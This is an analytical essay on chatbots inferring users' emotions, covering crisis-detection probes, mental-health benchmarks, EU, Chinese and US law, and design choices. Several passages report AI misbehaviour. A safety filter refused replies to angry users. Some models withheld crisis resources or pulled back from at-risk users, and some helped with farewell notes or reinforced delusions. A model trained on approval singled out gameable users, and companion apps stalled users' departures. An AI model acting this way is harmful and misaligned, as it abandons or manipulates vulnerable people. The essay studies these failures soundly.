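Half of the test cases were high-stakes, and in a set that balanced, a detector with 43% sensitivity and 1% false alarms has a precision of about 98%. Among the million users above, the same detector would correctly flag 645 people and wrongly flag 9,985, for a precision of 6%. Real traffic would probably be even harder, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases from the tests.

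Their solution is to run the probe on everything and send only uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more computation. For a given amount of computation, this did better than either method alone. They counted cases as uncertain if their scores were near the median, which makes sense when half the cases are positive. When only 0.15% are positive, however, the median conversation is an ordinary one, such as a request for a recipe. A company looking for rare crises would have to send the monitor the highest-scoring conversations instead.

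These probes also detect stakes rather than emotion. One low-stakes training example is a furious rant about where to have dinner, which claims that everyone is starving and waiting in agony. A calm question about a drug dose could be high-stakes without any distress. A distress probe would need its own training data and floor. McKenzie and colleagues did account for wording by removing training examples that a simple word classifier could sort too easily. They also found that as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it considerably, which is encouraging for developers who have few labelled examples of crises.

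### What a wrong flag costs

In the example, each correct flag comes with 7.4 false ones, so acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the benefit to one person in crisis outweighs the harm to 7.4 people who aren't. The benefit is almost certainly greater if the response is a banner that users can close, though a novelist may find it irritating and some people will feel misunderstood. Madad (2025) warns in *InvisibleBench* that sending people to a crisis line when they are only venting erodes trust, and those users may say less next time.

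A call to the police is very different because forced rescue can be dangerous for minority groups at higher risk of police violence, as Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) explain in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Some people avoid helplines because they fear a call will lead to involuntary hospitalization. If users believe that a chatbot may trigger a forced intervention, they have a reason to hide what they feel, and the detector will then miss more of them. Human review before anyone contacts a relative is a sensible precaution, but it can't scale to every flag, since at one billion users the detector in the example would produce more than 11 million a week.

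If a detector misses a crisis, the user may die, and some users mention their crisis only to the chatbot. But a correct flag is not a prediction of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. People also move in and out of crisis, sometimes within one conversation. A detector can identify someone who may need support now, which is all that most reasonable responses require.

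Ending the conversation is a poor way to limit the damage when a model fails to detect distress. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that cutting off someone in crisis may itself harm them, because it abandons them when they have just asked for help.

### Explicit and masked signals

The 0.15% covers users who show explicit signs. Others give only hints. In one of Madad's examples, a woman who has looked after her mother for months says, "I don't know how much longer I can keep doing this." She may be exhausted, or she may be thinking of killing herself.

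InvisibleBench tests four models on 17 caregiving scenarios that last from three to more than 20 turns and include both explicit and masked signals. Crisis detection scores ranged from 11.8% to 44.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest. Madad concludes that developers should use fixed rules to route crises instead of relying on the model. Fixed rules would help with "I want to die", but they would probably miss the caregiver, whose words also appear in thousands of complaints about work. With only 17 scenarios per model, the exact scores don't mean much. The scores also come from a safety category that covers response quality as well as detection, so some of the failures may come from models that noticed the crisis but handled it badly.

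*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental-health datasets. An automated judge that the researchers had checked against experts rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Several models were generally reliable when users disclosed a crisis explicitly. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so much more often. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly and relied heavily on stock replies.

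These results look much better than those from InvisibleBench, but the tests are too different to compare directly. Many of the messages are as plain as "I wish I didn't exist anymore", and the models had to answer only one at a time. GPT-4o mini also assigned the crisis categories. It had agreed with human experts more than the other candidates did, but it could still have put a masked crisis in the "no crisis" category. The study may therefore underestimate how often models miss hints.

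Results from 2026 show more progress on obvious crises than on less obvious ones. In May, the startup Mpathic released mPACT, a set of benchmarks designed by clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

Transluce found almost no cases of recent models endorsing or facilitating suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with a story about suicide when the details suggested that it was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. Distress is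 especially easy to miss in a request for help with writing, because the request also gives the model an ordinary task to do.

### Recognising a crisis without offering enough help

Nix reported in TIME on 9 October 2026 that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The study Nix describes is very probably *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which matches the description and came out of Scale AI the same month.

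Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they revised a language model's draft list of things a good reply should do and gave each item a weight. A model's score is the share of the total weight that its replies earn. Three language models judged the replies, and they agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

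The best of 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Reference replies that clinicians had edited while looking at the list scored 98.7%. Scores differed greatly between types of item.

| Items satisfied | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98% | 99% |
| Avoids harmful content | 95% | 97% |
| Shows compassion | 85% | 97% |
| Recognises the crisis | 83% | 93% |
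| Gives usable resources | 70% | 87% |
| Calms the situation | 46% | 75% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8% | 85% |

Rein and colleagues separated recognition from response by looking only at the replies that satisfied every item about recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these, the model missed at least one item about resources, such as a particular crisis service. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

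A chatbot that missed one item may still have offered help, so the researchers examined 200 of these conversations by hand and with a language model. In 94.5% of them, the chatbot had offered some route to human help, though sometimes only in an earlier reply. Applying the remaining 5.5% to the 35.3% means that a chatbot offered no such route in about 2% of the crises it had fully recognised. TIME's "frequently fail to refer" is fair if it means incomplete or generic referrals, but too strong if readers take it to mean no referral at all.

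The claim that chatbots are good at spotting distress also needs some qualification. The 25 models each answered the 713 relevant conversations three times, and 36,337 of the 53,475 replies satisfied every recognition item, so about a third missed at least one. Some of these misses are real failures. Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only 20% of the recognition items and often didn't recognize that a user was in crisis. But the clinicians also agreed least about this category, because they had no shared rule on whether a reply must name the distress or can simply respond to it well. A model that replies "I'm staying with you, is there someone nearby?" has probably recognized the distress, even if the reply is scored as a miss.

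Models did about as well on vague distress as on explicit danger in this test, scoring 71.6% on conversations with borderline intent and 70.7% on those with explicitly harmful intent. This is somewhat at odds with the earlier findings on masked signals. But each conversation has its own list of items, and the list for a vague one may require less of the model.

Longer replies also tended to satisfy more items. The leading model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and a linear adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh. That adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a helpline takes words, but someone in crisis may not want to read such a long reply.

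A model that recognises a crisis may leave out a resource because it can't write a better reply or because it prefers the shorter one. Rein and colleagues tested this by showing 22 of the models their own reply alongside one that satisfied an item they had missed. For 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify the complying reply when given the item, but didn't choose it as the better message without the item. When models explained their choices about resources, they defended leaving them out in 39% of cases. This may sometimes be right, since a list of phone numbers can feel dismissive. The result suggests that training models to recognise distress more accurately would do little for these cases, because the developer first has to decide what a good response contains.

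Other studies show the same kind of failure. In simulated conversations with teenagers in 2025, general chatbots gave no appropriate referral about 25% of the time, and companion chatbots did worse, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a model, OLMo, that pulled back as users revealed more risk factors. The model must have detected something to react, but its reaction left the user with less support. Sentio tested one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of seven risk factors, so its result shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

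One of the models in DistressBench returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations. It returned none in 34.2% of those where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The model's safety filter seems to have reacted to heated language, so it blocked angry users and let through people who described their plans calmly. A benchmark that only checked whether the model refused would have counted all of these missing replies as successes.

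## What the law forbids and requires

Some laws restrict emotion inference, and others are hard to obey without it. The EU bans most AI systems that infer employees' or students' emotions from their faces, voices or movements. New York requires companion chatbots to try to detect when users express suicidal thoughts, and China requires similar services to step in when a user is in extreme distress. The EU's ban depends on the data a system uses, while the New York and Chinese requirements depend on the kind of service, so the laws conflict less often than one might expect.

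### The EU's ban and biometric data

Article 3(39) of the EU's AI Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

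Article 5(1)(f) doesn't use the Act's defined term, "emotion recognition system", or mention biometric data. Taken literally, it would cover a program that infers an employee's frustration from an email. But the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, for consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

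The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Behavioural characteristics include how a person walks, speaks or types. Under the guidelines, the ban therefore covers a system that infers emotion from the way a person types a message, but not one that infers it from the written text.

The guidelines' example of text analysis is a mild one, a system that judges the tone of an article, but they also exclude from the ban any system that infers emotions from non-biometric data. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission has a good argument for this exclusion, because recital 44, which explains the ban, also refers to biometric data. But the recital cites limited reliability and the way emotional expression varies between cultures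 and within one person, and inference from text has the same problems.

The Commission's other examples, all of which involve biometric data, show how much depends on the setting.

| Use of the system | Banned by Article 5(1)(f)? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by voice | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice | No |
| An employer looks for signs of burnout or depression | Yes |
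| A system detects a pilot's fatigue | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| A learner chooses a language app that recognises emotion | No |
| A school requires students to use that app | Yes |

The medical exception is narrow, as the burnout example shows, and covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud. An employer may measure the stress of someone who operates dangerous machinery, but may not reuse the readings to judge that person's work.

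Emotion recognition from biometric data outside work and education is legal but "high-risk", which brings extra duties. These were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, as part of a package that would also amend EU data protection law. A company should check the current text of both laws before relying on the 2025 guidelines or the original dates.

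### Manipulation without biometric data

Two other bans in Article 5 can apply to a system that only reads text, in any setting. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

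A companion app that infers loneliness from a user's messages and deceives them into ruinous purchases could break the first ban. The second ban doesn't list distress as a vulnerability. Long-term depression may count as a disability, but a terrible week probably doesn't. The Act's recitals give extreme poverty as an example of an economic situation, so being short of money this month may not be enough either. Many of the sales tactics that Jiang and colleagues tested on anxious customers would probably fall outside both bans, since losing part of a $420 refund is unlikely to count as significant harm.

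Both bans cover systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a developer couldn't escape them just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. This matters for chatbots trained on users' approval, because the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues singled out gameable users without being instructed to.

### When an inferred emotion becomes health data

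The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to text as well as to biometric data. A message from an identifiable user is personal data, and so is a note that the user seems frustrated. A company needs a legal basis to process either and must tell users what it does with them.

These ordinary rules can be enough to stop emotion inference. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to recognise employees' and customers' emotions from their voices, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and didn't explicitly class them as biometric data that need special protection.

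The GDPR gives health data special protection. Article 4(15) defines them as personal data related to physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status, and Article 9 forbids processing them unless an exception applies. An inference that a user is probably suicidal almost certainly meets this definition, while an inference that the user is frustrated with a spreadsheet does not. Cases in between are harder to classify. One sad message suggests a mood, but a log of three months of hopeless messages suggests depression, even if no single message does.

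The Court of Justice has interpreted the protected categories broadly. In 2022 it ruled that they include information that people can deduce from other data, such as someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In 2024 it ruled that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even though the buyer may be ordering for someone else. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. A distress detector will therefore probably produce health data about everyone it flags, including those it flags wrongly, who may be the majority.

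The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Another allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent, and a user typing to a chatbot usually can. So a company that runs a distress classifier in the EU probably needs explicit consent, unless another exception applies, such as a national law that serves a substantial public interest.

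It is less clear how these rules apply to a model whose activations encode distress but which never outputs a label. The company still processes the message, which may itself contain health information. It is much harder to argue that the rules don't apply if the company trains a probe and stores its distress score next to the user's name.

### China's Interim Measures

China came close to requiring companion services to assess their users' emotions continuously. On 10 April 2026, five government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which came into force on 15 July. The Measures cover services that imitate a human personality and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction to the public in China (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Customer service,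 work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures are unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

Article 13 requires two levels of response, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation. When a provider finds that a user is having extreme mood swings, its service must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. When a user is clearly in a life-threatening state, such as attempting suicide, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is more cautious, since users choose whether to set it up and a person reviews each case before the contact is notified.

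The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) had published a draft on 27 December 2025 that went further on several points.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General monitoring | Assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service | Promptly identify safety risks to users |
| User explicitly threatens suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts the guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts the guardian or emergency contact |
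| Emergency contact details | Required for minors and elderly users | Required for users generally |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent needed for any interaction data | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |

The final text drops the duty to assess users' emotions, but providers will probably still have to assess emotion and dependence in some form to meet its other requirements. A provider that finds signs of excessive dependence must remind the user that they are talking to an AI. It must also file a safety assessment that covers how it identifies users in extreme states, both before launching a service and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

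The Measures also limit what the provider may do with what it learns. It may not pass interaction data to third parties unless the law allows it or the user clearly agrees, and it must let users copy and delete their chats. It may not manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Nor may it prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving, as several of the companion apps tested by De Freitas and colleagues did. But where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The power to shut down a service is probably a stronger deterrent.

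### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

In the United States, the duty to respond to distress comes from state law. Twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). California and New York have the most detailed rules.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. An operator may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

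From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, and they must use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. The number of referrals alone will be a poor measure of how well an operator detects crises, because an operator that detects most of them could report the same figure as one that raises many false alarms.

New York's law, Article 47, took effect on 5 November 2025 and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Its duty to detect is more explicit than California's. An AI companion must have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal expression and for referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025).

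The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) expressly includes text analysis among "emotional recognition algorithms", unlike the EU's definition. But a system counts as an AI companion only if it remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a personal dialogue. A chatbot that never brings up feelings first may therefore be covered by California's law but not New York's.

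In both states, the duty to refer depends on what the user expresses. "I want to die" clearly triggers it. The exhausted caregiver who says she doesn't know how much longer she can keep going is a harder case, and neither statute defines how explicit a user has to be.

Both states have since added laws for minors. California's, signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's governor signed that state's law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

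New York's new law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), applies to most conversational AI, including general chatbots. It lets operators offer certain features only to users they have determined to be adults. These features include unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. They also include using information about the user's health or well-being that is more than twelve hours old or comes from an earlier session.

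These restrictions could make a crisis harder to detect. Suppose a 16-year-old writes one evening that she can't go on, and the next day asks who would get her dog if she died. OpenAI designed its safety summaries to connect such messages, but for this user the new law appears to forbid using the first message to interpret the second. Article 47 remains in force, so a companion must still respond if she expresses suicidal thoughts again, but the new law has no explicit exception for remembering an earlier crisis. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by LaCasse, says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

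### Three cases

An employee in Germany writes "Third time I'm asking" to a workplace assistant, which infers frustration from the words and shortens its answer. On the Commission's reading, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act doesn't cover this inference. The employer still needs a legal basis for it under the GDPR and has to inform its staff.

If the employer collected the inferences into a weekly frustration score for managers, it would take on far more legal obligations. The ban would still not apply, but the AI Act separately treats systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, whatever data they use. The Budapest Bank decision also suggests that regulators will give weight to how little power employees have to object.

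The companion laws mostly don't apply here. California and New York exclude tools used only for productivity, and China excludes work assistants that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction. If the employee wrote that they wanted to die, these laws wouldn't normally require the assistant to respond, although any responsible developer would want it to.

Suppose the same assistant also records the pauses between keystrokes and how hard the employee types, and uses them to infer frustration. The conclusion is the same as before, but the data are biometric, so under the guidelines the ban applies. Calling it a wellness feature wouldn't exempt it, because the medical exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring. The ban wouldn't cover software that used the timings only to detect fatigue. A voice mode would raise the same issue, because tone of voice is biometric even though a transcript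 is text.

The company could raise two objections. First, the assistant's main purpose is to help with work, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotion only as a secondary function. Second, typing rhythms too crude to identify anyone might escape the ban if a court applied the GDPR's definition of biometric data, which covers only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. Recital 14 of the AI Act calls for the term to be interpreted in light of the GDPR. Few companies would want to risk such high fines to test these objections in court.

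A companion app detects despair in a user who says that nothing matters any more but doesn't mention suicide. In China, the app would have to calm the user and encourage them to seek help if this counts as an extreme mood swing. In California and New York, the duty to refer the user probably doesn't apply yet.

If the user then says they plan to kill themselves tonight, all three places require the provider to respond. In California and New York, the provider must refer an adult user to a crisis service. In China, the provider must also contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, so a false alarm there intrudes much more on the user's privacy.

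In the EU, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition doesn't prevent an app from detecting despair in text, but a flag recording that despair is very likely health data. It would be safest for the company to get explicit consent when the user signs up, use the flag only to offer support, and delete it soon afterwards. If the company instead used the flag to decide when to sell the user a subscription, consent to crisis support wouldn't cover that use, and the sale could break the ban on manipulation if it was likely to cause significant harm.

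## Deciding what a model should do with an inferred emotion

The law leaves most of these choices to developers. A chatbot that infers frustration from the deadline message can use the inference in several ways, and its developer can decide which to allow.

### Five separate decisions

1. **Whether to infer.** The model's activations represent the user as frustrated, or the developer runs a classifier that outputs a label.
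2. **Whether to adapt the tone.** The reply drops the cheerful opening and gets to the point.
3. **Whether to change the content.** The reply leaves out the explanation of what went wrong, or adds a draft email asking for an extension.
4. **Whether to tell the user.** The reply includes "you sound frustrated", or an indicator on the screen shows it.
5. **Whether to store or share the result.** The product saves "gets frustrated near deadlines" to the user's profile, or passes it to an employer or advertiser.

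A mistake in tone usually does little harm because the user can see it and complain, but a mistaken emotion label in a stored profile can affect every later conversation without the user knowing it's there.

Developers have the least control over the first decision, whether a model infers emotions at all. Language models learn to track emotion because doing so helps them predict text, and removing one emotion direction probably leaves copies elsewhere. Removing all of them would also damage ordinary abilities, since a model that couldn't represent grief would be bad at editing a condolence letter. Probably no developer can keep a promise that a chatbot never infers emotions.

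The developer can much more easily limit how the inference is used. It can decline to build a classifier, keep emotion labels out of the chatbot's memory and block advertisers' access. It can also check that the chatbot gives the same facts in reply to matched calm and emotional messages.

### Emotion as a guide to care

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to respond to users' emotions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave, largely through examples of good and bad replies. In one example, the user's father died last year, and their friends seem tired of hearing about it. The good reply recognises the grief and suggests a support group or a therapist, while the bad one tells the user to keep dwelling on it or move forward. In another, the user has just got into law school, and the model should congratulate them rather than ask whether they are ready for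 the work.

In another example, the user's emotional state also changes the content of the reply. The user feels incredible after two nights without sleep, wants to fly to Iceland tomorrow to "connect the final dots", and asks for the cheapest flights. The approved reply mentions the lack of sleep and encourages the user to rest and talk to a professional or someone they trust, without listing any flights.

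OpenAI holds its models to some of these principles more firmly than others. Context alone can override the guideline to be warm. Users and developers can explicitly override the guidance on mental-health conversations, but nobody can override the rule against undermining a user's human relationships. These details come from the October 2025 version of the principles. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, later revisions mainly added principles for teenagers and clarified how models should handle false premises and describe their own limits.

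Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who will lose their job unless they fix some code. Claude might notice the user's stress and consider whether to address it. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

They also explain why they avoid rules like "always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model trained to follow that rule even when it doesn't help might learn to prioritize avoiding blame over helping the person. They accept firm rules where mistakes are so serious that predictability matters most. That could justify fixed rules for responding to a suicidal crisis, but probably not for responding to frustration with a spreadsheet.

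The best argument for this position is that ignoring emotion isn't neutral, because a chatbot has to use some tone, and a breezy reply can hurt a bereaved user. Still, these documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way.

OpenAI's reply to the Iceland message is defensible, though critics can object that it is paternalistic. The user asked for flight prices and got advice about sleep. Adults are allowed to take impulsive trips, and looking up a price doesn't commit anyone to going. When a user wants to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concerns and then do it the user's way. But the Iceland message contains several signs of mania at once, and someone in a manic episode may spend money they can't get back, while waiting a day does little harm.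 The same reply would be insulting to a user who is just excited about the Northern Lights, and the model has only text to tell the two users apart.

Caring replies can also give false reassurance. *The Supportiveness–Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) tested six models on 80 invented questions about well-being, using three system prompts that asked for different amounts of support. Lalwani and Salam had a language model score the 1,440 replies, after checking its ratings against people's. Moderately supportive prompts improved empathy and kept the replies safe. Strongly validating prompts made the replies significantly less safe, although the size of the effect varied a lot between models. In its *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, the Integrity Institute warns that in long conversations, constant validation and apparent empathy can trap users in a feedback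 loop.

OpenAI's principles already rule out some false comfort. When a user complains that they are still bad at drawing faces, the principles count "I bet you're better than you think" as a failure and suggesting exercises as a success. So the objection applies to flattery, which a developer can reject while still responding to emotion. But writing the principle down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more factual errors with sad users, so a developer has to test for such errors.

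### The user's interests over time

A series of kind and accurate replies can still harm a user. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should examine the whole relationship. They use "socioaffective alignment" to describe how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological system it forms with its user, whose preferences change as the two interact.

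Developers typically align AI by specifying what people want, then using people's feedback to check whether the system provides it. To make this tractable, researchers have usually assumed that people's goals are stable and exist independently of the system. Kirk and colleagues argue that this assumption is false, especially once a user feels they are in a relationship with a chatbot.

People form such attachments easily. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary watched him build ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, and then asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. A modern chatbot that remembers its user and adapts to them is much harder to replace, and it can then change the preferences that developers use to judge it.

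Suppose a lonely user talks to a chatbot every evening and gives each conversation a thumbs-up. After three months he has stopped calling his friends and says he prefers the chatbot. Each conversation gave him what he wanted that evening, so his ratings don't show that anything went wrong. Kirk and colleagues want developers to balance immediate against long-term well-being, protect users' autonomy, and manage AI companionship so that users keep their human relationships. OpenAI's rule on human relationships addresses part of this, as does Anthropic's standard that users should only rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection.

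Deciding what is good for someone in the long run is difficult. A chatbot knows only what the user has typed, and this user may have stopped calling his friends because they treated him badly. There is also little evidence to guide the decision. Kirk and colleagues point out that most research on how people relate to computers comes from single sessions. Anthropic's standard suggests a partial answer, which is to ask the user whether he is happy with how much time he spends on the chatbot.

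To notice a three-month pattern, though, a product has to keep a three-month record of the user's moods. Developers could avoid keeping such a record for every user by studying long-term effects in volunteers and using the results to improve the model's behaviour for everyone, but they would miss some individual cases.

### Too unreliable or too intrusive

In its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research group, proposes banning emotion recognition in all contexts. EPIC counts text among the data that emotion recognition systems use. Its two main arguments for a ban apply to chatbots to different degrees.

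One argument is that the technology doesn't work. People often hide their anger to avoid conflict, and emotional expression varies between cultures and individuals. EPIC's evidence is mostly about faces and voices. It cites a review of more than 1,000 studies that found no reliable link between particular facial movements and emotions. It also cites an "aggression detector" for schools that reacted to coughing and cheering. These failures don't show that inference from text fails too, but the limited agreement between models and writers in Li and colleagues' study is a reason for caution.

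The other argument is that emotion recognition harms people's privacy and autonomy even when it works. People who know that a school or employer is monitoring their emotions may express themselves less freely, and they usually can't refuse the monitoring. In EPIC's most relevant example for chatbots, which involves text, some schools tracked students' searches on the pretext of preventing self-harm and ended up revealing students' sexual orientation or gender identity to parents and staff. This argument gets stronger as models improve, because a more accurate system reveals more, while the first argument gets weaker.

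Systems can also misread some groups more often than others. EPIC reports that facial emotion recognition systems link Black people's expressions to negative emotions more often than white people's, even when the expressions are identical. There is much less evidence about which groups language models misread in text. Developers need to measure error rates for each group before they can claim that the errors are fair. They can also restrict the system to actions that do little damage when it is wrong, such as offering a helpline.

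The main objection to a complete ban is that ignoring clear distress can cause harm. Someone who writes "I want to die" has told the chatbot how they feel, and a rule that prevented a response would protect their privacy but could endanger their life. A supporter of the ban could reply that a chatbot can respond to what users say without scoring, recording or reporting it. That works for plain statements but not for hints, because a chatbot has to infer something to respond to a hint.

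OpenAI accepts part of the privacy argument in its rules on sharing. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that staff review conversations in which users plan to harm others and may refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

### Letting users see and correct the inference

To give users control, Chen and colleagues built a chat interface with a dashboard that showed Llama-2-Chat's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. In the full version, users could correct an estimate, for example by setting "male" to 100%, and the chatbot would rewrite its answer.

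Nineteen people tried the dashboard. Each asked for advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a birthday party, using a plain chatbot for one task, a read-only dashboard for another and the full version for the third. After six rounds of conversation, the estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average.

Participants wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.0), and they were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot. Five described the inferences as uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. One participant said of the user model, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". The controls also helped people find bias. A man who asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got only eight days after setting his socioeconomic status to low, and a woman got better answers after setting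 her gender to male.

Over all rounds, the estimates were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The sample included eight men and eleven women, so the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, relying on users to correct the model's estimates would leave more of that work to women.

The sample was also narrow, since 16 of the 19 participants were students or researchers and only two were over 35. The study tested only one model and didn't include emotion.

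Emotion would be harder to display. It can change from one message to the next, so a correction may soon be out of date. Corrections can also be wrong, since someone in a manic episode might well change "elated" to "normal". Showing angry users a label such as "85% angry" is unlikely to calm them. A display also requires the system to produce an explicit label, which it might not otherwise need. A reasonable compromise is to show the inference only when a user asks, and always to respect corrections about tone. If a user writes "stop treating me as if I'm upset", the chatbot should stop, but still offer help if the user is clearly in danger.

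*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of inferences. The study's tool extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history, draws conclusions from them, and links each conclusion to the messages behind it. In the paper's example, the tool concludes from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the user may feel pressure to work while ill. Eighteen regular users judged 215 conclusions about themselves. They reacted more with curiosity than with distress, but most found at least one conclusion uncomfortable.

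Some of the uncomfortable conclusions were wrong or distorted, and participants wanted to correct or remove them. Others were accurate, but participants wanted to hide them or restrict who could use them. A good interface therefore needs both kinds of control. Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the conclusions, but much less comfortable with advertisers and other companies' apps using them. None of the study's six categories was emotion, and its participants may worry less about privacy than most people, since they were willing to upload their chats for research.

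### Four messages

The positions lead to similar replies more often than their general principles would suggest. The last three messages below are invented, like the first.

| Message | Tone | Content | Store or share the emotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Third time I'm asking. It's due at nine and nothing works." | Brief, with one apology | The quickest fix to try | No |
| "My mother died on Sunday. How many copies of the death certificate should I order?" | One sentence of condolence | The same answer anyone else would get | No |
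| "I don't see the point any more. Anyway, can you shorten this cover letter?" | Gentle and direct | The shorter letter, and a question about the first sentence | Not on this message alone |
| "I feel unstoppable! I'm putting all my savings into one stock tonight. Which broker is fastest?" | Friendly but not excited | The risk, then the answer | No |

The model barely needs to infer emotion from the deadline message, since the deadline alone justifies a short reply. Adding "I can tell you're frustrated" would only take up the user's time. The privacy objection becomes serious if a workplace assistant reports the user's frustration to a manager.

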